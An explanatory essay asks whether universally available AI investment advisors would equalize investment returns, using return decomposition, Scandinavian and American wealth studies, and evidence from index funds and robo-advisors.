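# Would universally available AI financial advice equalize investment returns?

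## The claim and what equal returns would mean

Investors earn very different rates of return. A rate of return is the gain on an investment over a period as a percentage of its starting value, so a saver whose $10,000 becomes $10,500 in a year has earned 5 percent. Some of the difference comes from how well people choose their investments, and for a long time mostly the wealthy paid for good help with choosing. Software has made such help cheaper, first through robo-advisors and then through AI advisors. A robo-advisor is a rule-based automated service that recommends or manages a portfolio (all the investments a person holds) based on answers to a questionnaire. An AI advisor is a system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that gives investment advice or acts on it. Some writers on the long-run economics of AI have assumed that if a pensioner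 can one day consult an AI advisor as good as any billionaire's, the two will earn the same percentage on their savings. Others have disputed this.

### Where the claim comes from

The clearest statement of the claim is in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, a January 2025 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander imagines the world after the "singularity", a point at which AI progress becomes fast enough to remake the economy, and supposes that AI then does all the work, including founding companies. People can no longer move up by getting a better job or starting a business, which leaves investing. But Alexander argues that "Everyone will have access to [approximately] equally good AI investment advisors", and so everyone will make the same rate of return. All existing fortunes then grow at the same speed, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly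 fixed however fast the economy grows. This applies only after the singularity. In the years just before it, Alexander expects some investors to do far better than others, for instance because shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else.

He presents all this as a summary of L Rudolf L's argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, from late December 2024. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, by which Rudolf means AI that does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people.) But the essay never mentions investment advisors or says that everybody will earn the same return. The closest passage is about talent. Rudolf writes that an AI star researcher can be copied, so everyone gets the star, or at least "everyone with enough money to burn on GPUs", the chips that run AI models. He concludes that people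 who hold significant capital when AI replaces labor will have a "permanent advantage". The revised version in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series by Rudolf and Luke Drago, doesn't mention advisors or equal returns either.

So the equal-returns step is Alexander's own, and the forecast of frozen inequality needs it. Rudolf argues that people will no longer be able to get ahead by working, but a shrewd investor of modest means could still overtake a careless heir unless returns were equal. Rudolf's aside about GPUs is, if anything, a reason to expect unequal returns, since how much a person gains from copied talent depends on how much of it they can pay to run. Alexander goes on to list eight reasons to doubt the forecast, including human extinction, wealth taxes and plutocrats with thousands of children, but none of them is that returns might be unequal.

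The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did question it, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They agree with Alexander that individual investing genius will presumably stop mattering once AIs do the investing. In a fully automated economy, they write, income inequality would settle at some high but steady level if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. But they expect saving rates and returns to differ. They expect unequal returns because some investments carry fixed costs, which weigh less on large investors, and because many fast-growing private firms take money only from large investors. AI could counteract this by making firms easier to value or by pooling small savings. They describe the outcome as a race between financial technology and the trends that favor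 the rich, and conclude that the gap "seems unlikely to vanish entirely".

That is a judgment about direction, with no estimate of how large the remaining gap would be, and Patel seems more worried about it than Trammell. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell guessed that owning a slice of the whole economy would keep getting easier for more people, partly because AI could lighten the disclosure work and other burdens that keep companies off public exchanges. Patel suggested that ordinary savers may have been able to keep pace with the economy only briefly, from the invention of index funds until about five years ago. (An index fund holds the companies in a whole market in proportion to their value.) Before index funds, he argued, even a very rich family would have struggled to keep pace, because a small fraction of the companies of a century ago account for most of the value created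 since, and a family that missed those companies fell behind.

All of these forecasts also assume, among other things, that humans will still own most of the capital and that the law will still protect it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* spells out these premises in reply to Trammell and Patel. The question about advice matters even to someone who doubts them, because people already use AI advisors and already earn unequal returns.

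### The parts of a return

A difference of a few percentage points in annual return compounds into a large difference in wealth. If $10,000 earns 4 percent every year and the gains are reinvested, it grows to 10,000 × 1.04³⁰, or about $32,400, after 30 years. At 7 percent, it grows to about $76,100, which is nearly three times the profit.

Whether an AI advisor could have helped the first investor depends on where the three missing points went. Financial economists usually answer that kind of question by splitting a return into parts. For an investor i over one year:

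r_i = r_f + β_i(R_m − r_f) + α_i − fee_i + luck_i

Here r_i is the investor's rate of return, and r_f is the risk-free rate, which is roughly what a government pays on a short loan that nobody expects it to default on. R_m is the return on the whole market, so R_m − r_f is the extra return investors earned that year for taking the market's risk. This extra return is negative in a bad year but positive in an average one, because few people would put up with the ups and downs of shares for the same return as a safe loan.

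Beta (β) measures a portfolio's market risk, meaning how strongly it moves with the whole market. A broad index fund has a beta of about 1. Someone who keeps 60 percent of her money in that fund and 40 percent in short-term government debt has a beta of 0.6, so when the market beats the safe rate by 10 points, she beats it by 6. She also loses less when the market falls. Alpha (α) is the return above what market risk alone would explain, and it can be negative. The fee is what the investor pays for funds, trades and advice, as a percentage of the money invested. Luck is the part of the return that nobody could have foreseen and that is specific to this investor, such as the effect of a fire at a factory owned by a company whose shares she holds.

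An investment's expected return is the average of the returns it might produce, in which good and bad luck cancel out. The realized return is what the investor actually gets, including the effects of luck and the market's performance.

The two savers may already hold different investments. In this invented but plausible example, the risk-free rate is 2 percent and the market returns 7 percent in an average year. The richer saver holds only the index fund, at a cost close to zero, and expects 2 + 1 × 5 = 7 percent. The poorer saver has the cautious 60–40 mix and pays 1 percent a year to the firm that sold it to her, so she expects 2 + 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 4 percent. Her expected return is 3 points lower, 2 because she takes less risk and 1 because of the fee.

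The same arithmetic works for groups. The return gap is the difference in average return between two groups of investors, such as richer and poorer ones. Across a large group good and bad luck mostly cancel, and r_f is the same for everybody, so what remains is

gap = (β_rich − β_poor)(R_m − r_f) + (α_rich − α_poor) − (fee_rich − fee_poor)

where each symbol now stands for a group's average. A gap that lasts for decades between millions of rich and millions of poor savers has to come from risk, alpha or fees. The gap is real, as research on household wealth has found, and its causes decide how much good advice can do about it.

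Fees are the easiest part. An advisor that steers people to low-fee funds removes most of that term if its own running cost is small relative to the sum invested.

Alpha is harder because mistakes, information and access all affect it. Mistakes make it negative. If a saver leaves cash in an account that pays nothing while safe government debt pays 2 percent, her alpha on that money is −2, and any competent advisor, human or AI, would tell her so. Information can make alpha positive when an investor knows something about a company that its price does not yet reflect. Sharing that information cannot give everyone the advantage, because the investors in a public market together own all of it. Before fees, their average return, weighted by the money each has invested, is the market's return, so one investor's positive alpha must be offset by negative alpha for others. Access also shows up as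 alpha if returns are compared with those of public shares. A fund that invests in private firms may earn more than its beta explains, and a small saver may be unable to invest in it even if her AI advisor has told her about it.

Advice can change beta, and often should, but a good advisor has no reason to move every client to the same number. Someone who needs her savings for a house deposit in two years has good grounds for a low beta, and a 25-year-old saving for retirement has grounds for a higher one. Over long periods, this choice alone can make people's wealth diverge. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with the Kelly rule, a formula for taking the amount of risk that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. The rule uses the logarithm because losses compound too (a 50 percent loss takes a 100 percent gain to undo), so an investor can fall behind by taking too much risk as well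 as too little. Suppose that everyone has equally good advice, saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, but people differ in their appetite for risk, and some invest roughly as the rule prescribes. Then, technicalities aside, the longer the horizon, the more certain those people are to end up owning almost everything.

The remaining cause of unequal returns is luck. Advice cannot remove it, but can reduce its effect by getting people to spread their money over many holdings, so that a fire at one company's factory matters little.

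### Three readings of the claim

People who say AI will give everyone the same returns may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest reading is that everyone will get advice of equal quality, and even this may be too strong. Trammell and Patel write that everyone with a given budget for investment advice will get the best advice it can buy, so advice would be equal among people who spend the same amount. They add that an automated version of a trading firm like Jane Street, with private knowledge built up over years, might for a while get more from the same spending than an outsider, though they expect that advantage to fade.

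A more demanding reading is that everyone will have the same expected return for the same risk. In the equation, two people who choose the same beta would then have the same alpha after fees. Equal advice does not guarantee this. Trammell and Patel mention one reason, which they credit to the economist Thomas Piketty. A larger portfolio may not need proportionally more advice to earn the same return. Suppose it takes $500 of computing a year to keep $100,000 well invested, and $5,000 to do equally well with $10 million. The smaller investor pays 0.5 percent and the larger one 0.05 percent. Although their advisors are equally good, the larger investor earns 0.45 percentage points more each year after paying for advice. Closed private funds would also give richer investors higher returns.

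Investors can also have equal expected returns without equal advice. Someone who knows nothing about finance and buys a cheap index fund has the same expected return on public shares as a client of the best advisor who buys the same fund. For ordinary savers, a good part of what the claim promises may therefore depend more on which products they can buy than on how good their advisor is.

This second reading is also compatible with very unequal results. If an AI advisor eliminates the poorer saver's 1 percent fee but doesn't change her cautious mix of investments, her expected return is 5 percent, the same as anyone else's at her level of risk. If she earned that every year for 30 years, her $10,000 would grow to about $43,200. The richer saver, earning 7 percent, would still have $76,100. Eliminating the fee would close about a quarter of the gap between their final sums.

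The strongest reading is that everyone's realized returns will be equal, which would require eliminating differences due to luck as well. Suppose two investors with identical advisors each put $10,000 into a different new company, and each company is equally likely to triple in value or to fail completely, independently of the other. Both investors have an expected return of 50 percent, but half the time one of them ends up with $30,000 and the other with nothing. If each had put $5,000 into each company, they would always have ended up with the same amount. Realized returns are equal when investors hold the same things, and two people with equally good advisors may not.

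*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate...* (2026), a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong, takes this to an extreme. Everyone with money gets the same powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to earn the highest return it can. The AIs find thousands of promising ideas with varied payoffs, and some get ahead early by chance. The fastest growers use their gains to take over the next-best opportunities until one conglomerate owns nearly everything, with enormous shares held by the people whose AI was lucky at the start. This final consolidation depends on the strong assumption that a company never becomes less efficient as it grows, but the early differences in returns do not. Clients with identical advisors earn different returns once they hold different risky assets, and according to the post, AIs that spread their bets will probably not be the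 ones that grow fastest.

Equal realized returns would require everyone to hold much the same portfolio over the same period at the same cost, and so to take the same risk. A good advisor would advise against this, because a retiree living off her savings and a 25-year-old with decades of earnings ahead should hold different portfolios, which in most years will earn different returns.

Alexander's argument falls between the second and third readings. Each person would keep exactly the same place in the distribution of wealth only if realized returns were equal. The rich as a group would keep their current share if rich and poor earned the same return on average, leaving aside how much each group saves. Even that requires more than equal expected returns for equal risk, because the two groups would also have to take about the same amount of risk, and people with little to fall back on have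 reason to take less.

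## Why investors earn different returns now

Returns on wealth are hard to measure in most countries because few governments know what all their citizens own. Norway's government has this information because it taxes wealth, and it gets most of its figures from banks, brokers and employers rather than from individuals' own reports. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020), Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues used these tax records to calculate yearly returns for most Norwegians aged 20 to 75 from 2005 to 2015, about 33 million returns in all.

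Norwegians earned an average of 3.8 percent a year after inflation on their net worth (what they own minus what they owe). The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual returns vary around the average, was 8.6 percentage points. Both figures give more weight to wealthier people. When everyone is weighted equally, the average is about zero and the standard deviation is 22.1 points, because poorer people's returns were lower and varied much more.

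People at the 90th percentile of net worth (richer than 90 percent of the population) earned average annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th. Taxes reduced this gap to 10 points, because Norway taxes larger fortunes and lets borrowers deduct interest. Even 10 points is far more than an ordinary saver's fees and cautious investments could explain. Most of the gap comes from debt and how the calculation treats it.

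### How debt produces the lowest returns

Fagereng and colleagues measure a person's annual return as the income from the person's assets minus the interest the person pays, divided by the value of the assets. Income includes gains in value and the rent that homeowners save. They divide by assets rather than net worth because net worth is often negative or close to zero, which would give absurd results.

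Suppose a recent graduate has $10,000 in the bank and owes $70,000 at 2 percent interest after inflation. She pays $1,400 a year in interest, so if her savings only keep pace with inflation, her return is −14 percent. She may have made no mistake, because the degree she borrowed for doesn't count as an asset, and neither do cars, boats or holiday cabins. Her debts are seven times her assets, which is about average for the second-poorest tenth of Norwegians, although a few very heavy borrowers probably pull that average up. In the poorest tenth, debts average twelve times assets and are mostly low-interest long-term loans such as mortgages. At the very bottom, the average return is about −20 percent. Some of these people are young entrepreneurs who borrowed to start a company. Business owners are as common in the poorest 1 percent as in the richest 10 percent.

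The gap is much smaller without debts, houses and private businesses. On financial wealth (bank deposits, bonds, funds and listed shares), Norwegians at the 90th percentile earned only 1.6 percentage points more than those at the 10th. Investment advisors mostly deal with financial wealth.

Private businesses make up 85 percent of the assets of the richest 0.01 percent of Norwegians, compared with about 2 percent for people in the upper middle of the wealth distribution. These businesses returned an average of 10.4 percent a year after inflation, while shares, funds and other risky financial assets returned 4.2 percent. But the standard deviation was 52 percentage points, and half of the money in private businesses earned about 0.5 percent or less, so a minority of very successful firms produced most of the high average.

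Fagereng and colleagues also checked whether the same people did well year after year. Differences in wealth, education, age and the mix of assets and debts explained about a third of the variation in returns on net worth. Adding a separate constant for each person, to capture anything lasting about them, raised that share to half. The lasting differences showed up mainly in borrowing. The personal constants raised the explained share from 19 to 52 percent for the interest rates people paid on their debts, but only from 74 to 76 percent for returns on financial wealth. Once you know what kinds of financial assets a Norwegian held in a given year, knowing who they are tells you very little more about their return. This suggests there was little lasting skill at picking funds or shares that an AI advisor could have spread to everyone else.

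### Different rates on the same safe deposit

The best evidence of skill comes from bank deposits. Norway guarantees deposits of up to 2 million kroner (about $260,000), so a saver who accepts 1 percent from one bank when another pays 2 percent gets no extra safety. Fagereng and colleagues looked at about 25 million yearly returns on these deposits and found that some people persistently earned more than others, even after allowing for the size of the deposit, the bank and the person's age. The standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points across people and 0.9 points across banks. The differences between banks gave savers a reason to shop around, and people with more schooling tended to use the banks that paid more.

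An AI advisor could close this gap by telling everyone which bank pays best. But the 2.6-point figure may overstate the gap, because it gives a $600 account as much weight as a $200,000 one. The spread of returns on all safe assets was only 1.9 points when weighted by the size of the holdings. Banks also paid roughly 0.9 points more on balances ten times larger. Within the same bank, savers with five more years of schooling earned only 0.06 points more interest, so any advantage educated savers had probably came from their choice of bank.

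Inertia plausibly explains some of the difference in returns, but the evidence for it is shaky. Fagereng and colleagues write that returns fall as an account gets older, which would happen if banks attracted customers with temporary high rates and relied on them not to leave. But the estimate for account age in their results table has the opposite sign.

Depositors might also earn low interest because the bank gives them other services for free. The Norwegian researchers doubt this, because Norwegian banks charge separately for payments and cards. This complicates the comparison with Sweden, where another team assumed that low interest does pay for such services.

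### Risk-taking in Sweden

Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, studied all Swedish households from 2000 to 2007, using records of each bank account, security, property and private firm they held. They too found that richer households have higher expected returns. The expected annual return on net wealth exceeded that on safe government debt by 4.5 percentage points for a household in the middle of the wealth distribution and by 8.3 points for one in the richest 0.01 percent. But they concluded that nearly all of the extra return was compensation for market risk.

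The richest 0.01 percent could expect to earn 3.6 percentage points a year more on their financial wealth than households in the middle. About two-thirds of the difference came from holding less cash. The very rich had 60 percent of their financial wealth in shares and funds, compared with 20 percent for households in the middle. The remaining third came from owning riskier shares. No group's alpha differed significantly from that of the middle group.

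Bach and colleagues found the same pattern in 28 years of tax filings by American charitable foundations. Foundations worth more than $5 billion beat the safe rate by 4.3 points a year, and those worth less than $1 million beat it by 3.0. The large foundations also had a higher beta, 0.55 against 0.39. Dividing each group's excess return by its beta gives about 7.75 points for both, so the large foundations earned more because they took more risk.

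Two careful studies of neighboring countries reached very different views of skill, partly because Fagereng and colleagues measured realized returns while Bach and colleagues mainly estimated expected ones. Share prices swing so much that eight years of data give a poor estimate of what a portfolio earns on average. The Swedish team therefore estimated how strongly each asset moved with Swedish shares, world shares, house prices and a few other common influences, then assigned it the return that such exposure had earned over about three decades. Realized and expected returns can differ greatly. From 2001 to 2008, the richest 0.01 percent and the middle group realized almost the same return on net wealth, about 2.5 percentage points above the safe rate, because markets did worse than their long-run average. Anyone who looked only at those years would have concluded that the very rich gained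 nothing from their risky portfolios.

The Norwegian team reasonably replies that people's wealth grows at the rate they actually earn. Estimating expected returns also hides bad timing, because it gives everyone who holds a share the same return on it, whenever they bought or sold. Timing seems to have mattered a great deal in Norway. Between 2005 and 2015, households' listed shares beat the safe rate by 5.4 percentage points a year, while the market as a whole beat it by 11.2. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the gap to households buying near the peak and selling near the bottom in 2008 and 2009.

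The two teams also measured some things differently. The Swedish team treated low interest on deposits as payment for banking services and assumed that all deposits earn the safe rate, which excluded the differences that the Norwegian team took as a sign of skill. The Swedish team valued private firms by comparing them with similar listed companies, whereas the Norwegian team calculated returns by dividing a firm's profits by its value for tax. The Swedish team also did not count high borrowing costs as poor performance. Its finding that the rich have no special skill is therefore compatible with many poorer people making expensive mistakes with deposits and loans.

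Risk doesn't seem to explain all the differences in the Norwegian data. Richer people earned more than poorer people even within the same class of financial asset, and even when their returns fluctuated equally. But the gap in returns on financial wealth between the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 1.6 percentage points, and risk accounts for some of that. The part that skill could explain is therefore small compared with the headline gap of 18 points.

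### Where the rich did not earn more

This pattern does not hold everywhere. Longmuir (2026) found no systematic link between returns and financial wealth in the Netherlands, using a household survey and a model that relates each asset's return to movements in the world market. This result fits reasonably well with Norway, where the gap in returns on financial wealth was also small. It is harder to reconcile with the results from Sweden, where richer households' financial portfolios clearly had higher expected returns. In Longmuir's simulations, Dutch inequality stays stable if current conditions continue. It grows if returns rise or become more unequal, but grows less if more households hold risky investments.

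Since 1980, the richest tenth of Americans have earned annual returns 1.7 percentage points higher than everyone else's, but before 1980 their returns were 1.4 points lower. These figures come from *Scale-Dependent Returns and the Interest Rate* (Hayati, 2025), which used household surveys going back to 1949.

Hayati explains the gap by changes in interest rates. Richer households keep more of their wealth in shares and private businesses, whose value depends on profits many years away. When interest rates rise, distant profits are worth less today, so the prices of these assets fall. By the paper's estimates, an unexpected rise of one percentage point in inflation-adjusted interest rates lowers share prices by about 20 percent and barely changes the value of bank deposits. Inflation-adjusted rates rose until about 1980 and then fell for four decades. Hayati calculates that these changes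 account for the whole gap before 1980 but only about 0.5 of the 1.7 percentage points since. When rates jumped after 2020, the richest tenth again earned less, although that evidence comes from a single survey interval.

The rich earned lower returns until 1980, and the gap reversed when interest rates did, so differences in advice can't be the main cause. But Hayati had to assign every household the average capital gain for each type of asset, so the numbers leave out any tendency of poorer people to hold worse shares or worse-located houses. These differences may well matter. *Asset Ownership, Rates of Return, and the U.S. Working Class*, which covers 1989 to 2022, reports that working-class households earned lower returns than others even though, apart from businesses, they held similar types of assets.

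### Investors who already have advisors

Some investors already live in roughly the world that the equal-returns claim describes, because they all have professional help. *Asset Allocation and Returns in the Portfolios of the Wealthy* (Balloch and Richers, 2023) studies about 180,000 American portfolios on Addepar, a software platform wealth managers use to track clients' investments. Half of the portfolios held less than about $600,000 at the end of 2022, but more than 4,000 were large enough to place their owners among the richest 0.01 percent of Americans.

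Between 2016 and 2022, clients with less than $3 million earned an average of 3.88 percent a year, and those with more than $100 million earned 4.33 percent, a difference of less than half a percentage point. Both groups earned much less than the 11.1 percent a year that American shares returned, partly because many clients joined the platform late and were there mainly for the fall in markets in 2022. Returns on private funds and other alternatives to public markets rose with wealth, while returns on cash, bonds and public shares did not rise significantly. These alternatives made up more than a quarter of the largest portfolios and less than a tenth of the smallest.

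This is only a rough guide to what universal advice would do. Even the smaller clients are well off by national standards, and the platform has little information on their debts, even though debt produced most of the gap in Norway. People who hire a wealth manager may also already be more careful with money. The sample period was short, and interest rates were very low for much of it.

The portfolios are more useful as evidence about whether individual investors would realize equal returns. Among clients with less than $3 million, the standard deviation of returns across investors was 5.1 percentage points, more than ten times the gap in returns between the smallest and largest portfolios. Among those with more than $100 million, it was 5.9 points. These clients don't all have the same advisor or want the same amount of risk, so an identical AI advisor might narrow the spread, but it would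 have to narrow it a lot to make returns equal.

### Which causes advice can reach

Of the causes that advice can address, expensive debt does the most damage per dollar. After inflation, Norwegians paid an average of 9.6 percent on consumer debt and earned 0.8 percent on safe assets. At those rates, someone with $5,000 of each who uses the savings to pay off the debt gains $440 a year without market risk. A sensible advisor might tell her to keep some of the savings for emergencies, but paying off debt with the rest would still gain her more than almost any change in her investments.

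Advice won't let everyone borrow at the same interest rate, though. In Sweden, households in the second-poorest tenth paid 7 percentage points above the safe rate on their debts, while the richest 0.01 percent paid 1 point above it. Bach and colleagues attribute the difference to the rich being safer borrowers and taking larger loans. An advisor can help a poor household borrow less or find a cheaper lender, but can't make it as attractive to lenders as a rich household.

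Idle cash is an easier problem to fix, but fixing it gains savers less. Deposit returns have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across Norwegian banks. If the spread is similar elsewhere, a saver who moves $10,000 from an average bank to one that is one standard deviation above average might gain $90 a year.

Bad timing lowered Norwegian households' returns on listed shares by almost 6 percentage points a year, if the comparison with the market is right. But the average Norwegian had only about 2 percent of their assets in shares and share funds, so the loss was roughly 0.1 percentage points a year on their total assets. The same mistake would cost far more in a country where people keep their retirement savings in shares. An advisor would have to persuade frightened people not to sell, which is harder than recognizing that selling is a mistake.

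Poor diversification is widespread, but advice can correct only some of it. Bach and colleagues estimate that it explains about half of the variation in Swedish households' returns in a given year. But for most families, the undiversified asset is their home. In the middle of the distribution, more than half of the risk in a household's real estate (measured by variance) was specific to the property or its area, compared with about a quarter of the risk in its funds and shares. An advisor can tell a client to replace three shares with an index fund, but a homeowner can't easily spread the money in her house across many properties.

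The very rich may have the most to gain from diversifying, because so much of their wealth is in one or two companies. The richest 0.01 percent of Swedes could expect their assets to beat the safe rate by 7.9 percentage points in an average year. Because a loss takes a larger percentage gain to undo, their long-run growth rate was only about 2.9 points above the safe rate. If AI advisors persuaded them to diversify without taking less market risk, their fortunes would tend to grow faster, and the gap between them and other investors could widen.

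The studies provide less evidence about fees. Balloch and Richers found that when the wealthiest and least wealthy clients held the same alternative investment on the same date, the wealthiest earned 0.8 percentage points more a year, which they think may be due to better timing or lower fees. If lower fees are the reason, some of the advantage probably comes from bargaining power, which a small investor doesn't gain by learning that a fee is too high.

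Advice can do little about other causes. A household with only $2,000 has to keep most of it in cash because it may need the money next month. In the poorest fifth of Swedish households, cash made up about half of all assets, compared with 3 percent among the richest 0.01 percent. Much of that difference would remain even with good advice. An investment advisor also can't give its clients a successful company, although it could help some of them run one. Luck also affects returns. In Norway, about half of the variation in yearly returns was still unexplained after Fagereng and colleagues accounted for each person's wealth, portfolio and lasting characteristics.

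Willingness to take market risk is the most important cause in the Swedish data and the hardest to classify. Bach and colleagues write that most people seem "unwilling or unable" to take the risks that the rich take, and the equal-returns claim depends heavily on which it is. A household may keep 80 percent of its financial wealth in cash because it could not afford to lose the money, or because the ups and downs would make its members miserable. An advisor who respects its wishes will leave the portfolio, and the lower return, roughly as they are. Another household may hold the same portfolio because nobody has explained index funds to it, and advice could add several percentage points a year to the return on the money it moves. We can't distinguish these households from tax records and balance sheets, but we might be able to from how people respond when offered low-cost funds and automatic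 advice.

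## What index funds and robo-advisors have already equalized

For decades, savers have been able to follow good investment advice at almost no cost. The advice is to buy a fund that holds the whole market, keep adding to it and otherwise leave it alone. Index funds gave most people with savings a way to follow the first part of that advice. Robo-advisors went further by working out how to split a client's money between shares and safer investments. If cheap, good advice equalizes returns, the effect should already be visible among people who use these products.

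### The arithmetic behind index funds

The economist William Sharpe made the case for index funds with little more than addition. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, defines a passive investor as someone who holds every security in a market in proportion to its value, which is what an index fund does. Everyone else is an active investor. If passive investors own a fraction w of the market, the market's return is a weighted average:

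R_m = w × R_passive + (1 − w) × R_active

Passive investors own a share of the whole market, so before costs they earn the market return, R_m. The equation then holds only if active investors, taken together, also earn R_m.

Suppose a market is worth $100 million and passive investors own $40 million of it. Over the next year it rises by 7 percent, to $107 million. Passive investors own 40 percent of every company, so they now have $42.8 million. The other $64.2 million belongs to active investors, who started with $60 million and so also gained 7 percent. Some of them may have done much better, but if half of the active money earned 9 percent, the other half must have earned 5 percent, whether the investors are amateurs, professionals or AI systems.

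After costs, the average passive dollar earns more than the average active dollar. In 2025, American passive funds charged an average of 0.10 percent a year and active funds 0.57 percent, according to the *2026 US Fund Fee Study* by Evens and McCann (2026) of the research firm Morningstar. After those fees, the average passive dollar in the example earns 6.90 percent and the average active dollar 6.43 percent. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over 30 years to about $74,000 in the passive fund and $64,900 in the active one. Active investors also trade more, which adds costs beyond the fee.

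Sharpe's proof covers one period at a time and assumes that passive investors already own the market when the period begins. Pedersen (2018) points out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that the market keeps changing as companies list shares, issue more, buy some back and disappear, so a passive investor has to trade to keep holding everything. Someone who bought 1 percent of every listed American company and never traded again could have owned only about 0.6 percent of the market ten years later. Tracking all listed American shares from 1926 to 2015 took an average turnover of 7.6 percent of the portfolio a year, although about a third of that came from mergers and other changes that may not have required a trade.

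Passive investors tend to lose a little on the trades their funds make to keep matching an index. When a company joins the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, every fund that tracks the index has to buy its shares at about the same time, which pushes up the price. Active investors who already own the shares can sell at a profit. Pedersen cites an estimate that this costs S&P 500 index investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. The cost isn't part of a fund's fee, and it doesn't show up when the fund's return is compared with the index's, because the index also adds the company at the higher price.

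So active investors as a group can do slightly better than the market before fees, contrary to the usual reading of Sharpe. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, but he doesn't claim that most people should buy it. In the research he reviews, the average active mutual fund either matched the market after fees or lagged it, depending on the sample and the benchmark. Managers working for pension funds and other large institutions did better, beating their benchmarks by 0.42 percentage points a year after fees in one study. Pedersen's explanation is that finding a good manager takes effort and money, and large investors can more easily spend both.

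That would give large investors a small advantage over everyone else. But the hidden cost of indexing falls equally on rich and poor people who own the same index fund, so it creates no gap between them. Pedersen expects this cost to grow if most investors become passive, since prices would then contain less information.

### How active funds have performed

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money by licensing its indexes to fund companies, has compared active funds with those indexes since 2002. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that 79 percent of active funds that invest in large American companies earned less than the S&P 500 in 2025. There have been only three years in the past 25 when most of these funds beat the index. The count treats funds that closed or merged as having lagged the index, because leaving them out would make active funds look more successful.

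The S&P 500 should have been easier to beat in the first half of 2026, because small and medium-sized companies rose much faster than large ones and a manager could have bought a few of them. Even so, 67 percent of large-company funds lagged the index, according to *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* by Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026). Some other types of fund did better. For example, only 38 percent of emerging-market funds lagged their index, but six months is too short to tell skill from luck. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95 percent of American stock funds earned less than a broad American index, a figure that Swedroe quotes in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*.

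Counting funds can mislead, though, as Sharpe warned. In 2025, 82.5 percent of funds in the large-company "core" category lagged the S&P 500, and the simple average of their returns was 14.3 percent. But the average weighted by the money in each fund was 19.7 percent, above the index's 17.9 percent, according to DALBAR (2026), a firm that studies investor behavior. A few very large funds must have done well while many small ones did badly. Ganti suggests that the large funds may have had lower costs per dollar or better information. These results don't contradict Sharpe's arithmetic, because mutual funds are not the only active investors and can also hold shares from outside the index. A small saver can buy a large fund as easily as a small one, so the success of large funds doesn't by itself favor the rich.

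Wealthier clients' managers mostly lagged too. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* covers institutional accounts and "wrap" accounts, which brokers run for individual clients for a single fee. In 2025, 67 percent of the institutional accounts and 75 percent of the wrap accounts that invested in large American companies earned less than the S&P 500 even before fees. This casts doubt on the idea that professional selection gives large investors a dependable advantage, although a count of accounts in one year can't rule out the modest average gain that Pedersen cites. Someone with $500 in an S&P 500 fund did better on large American shares that year than most clients of professional managers.

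### What cheap funds did to fees

Fees on American funds averaged 0.32 percent of the money invested in 2025, down from 0.80 percent in 2006. Many of the best-known index funds now charge less than 0.05 percent, and Fidelity has offered some that charge nothing since 2018. Funds cut their fees, but the Investment Company Institute (2026), the fund industry's trade association, also considers investors' move to cheaper funds a significant cause of the decline. Evens and McCann found that by the end of 2025, about 77 percent of the money in American stock funds was in the cheapest fifth of those funds.

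This is probably the clearest case of shared advice equalizing something. But these averages are weighted by dollars invested, and wealthy people own most of those dollars, so the averages don't show what a typical small saver pays. Firms also keep launching expensive funds. About a fifth of the 1,538 funds that opened in 2025 were designed to magnify share price movements. These funds charge an average fee of 1.17 percent and are generally unsuitable for long-term savers.

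The averages also leave out much of the cost of advice. Advisors used to earn commissions that investors paid through higher fund fees, but many now charge their clients directly. Evens and McCann conclude that advisor fees are displacing fund costs. A client who pays an advisor 1 percent a year to put her money in a fund that charges 0.05 percent pays 1.05 percent in total, nearly all of it for advice. Robo-advisors and AI advisors can still save her most of the advisor's fee, but they can save her little on the fund.

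### Same fund, different returns

Two people can own the same fund, pay the same fee and earn very different returns. Suppose a fund gains 20 percent in one year and loses 10 percent in the next. Someone who invests $10,000 at the start ends up with $10,800, a gain of about 3.9 percent a year. Someone else invests $1,000 at the start and, encouraged by the first year's gain, adds $9,000 just before the second year. She ends up with (1,200 + 9,000) × 0.9 = $9,180, a loss of $820. Adjusted for the timing of her investments, her return is about −7.5 percent a year.

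*Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation for nearly 23,000 American funds. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, the funds returned 9.9 percent a year, but the average dollar in them earned 8.7 percent because of when investors bought and sold. Among funds that hold American shares, the shortfall was 1.1 percentage points in active funds and 0.1 points in index funds.

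Ptak doesn't credit indexing itself with curing bad timing, because index funds had wider shortfalls than active funds in some other markets. In foreign shares, the shortfall was 1.6 points for index funds and 0.8 for active ones. How people use a fund seems to matter more. Many Americans own broad funds through retirement plans at work, which invest part of every paycheck automatically, and they have little reason to trade. People who bought bitcoin funds in the two years after their launch in January 2024 behaved differently. Their average dollar gained about 22 percent a year, nearly 14 points less than the funds themselves.

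Some of these shortfalls come from when people have money to invest, rather than from mistakes. A worker who invests monthly has little money in the fund during its early years, so if those years are the best ones, her return will fall short of the fund's. Ptak cautions against treating the figures as proof that ordinary investors are foolish. An AI advisor could talk investors out of selling in a panic, but it couldn't remove the shortfall that comes from not having the money to invest earlier.

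Investors in the same fund also differ in how much of their savings they put into it. Pedersen calls this "an active choice even for the passive", and index fund investors still have to make it themselves. In the earlier example of the two savers, this choice alone made the poorer one's return 2 percentage points a year lower.

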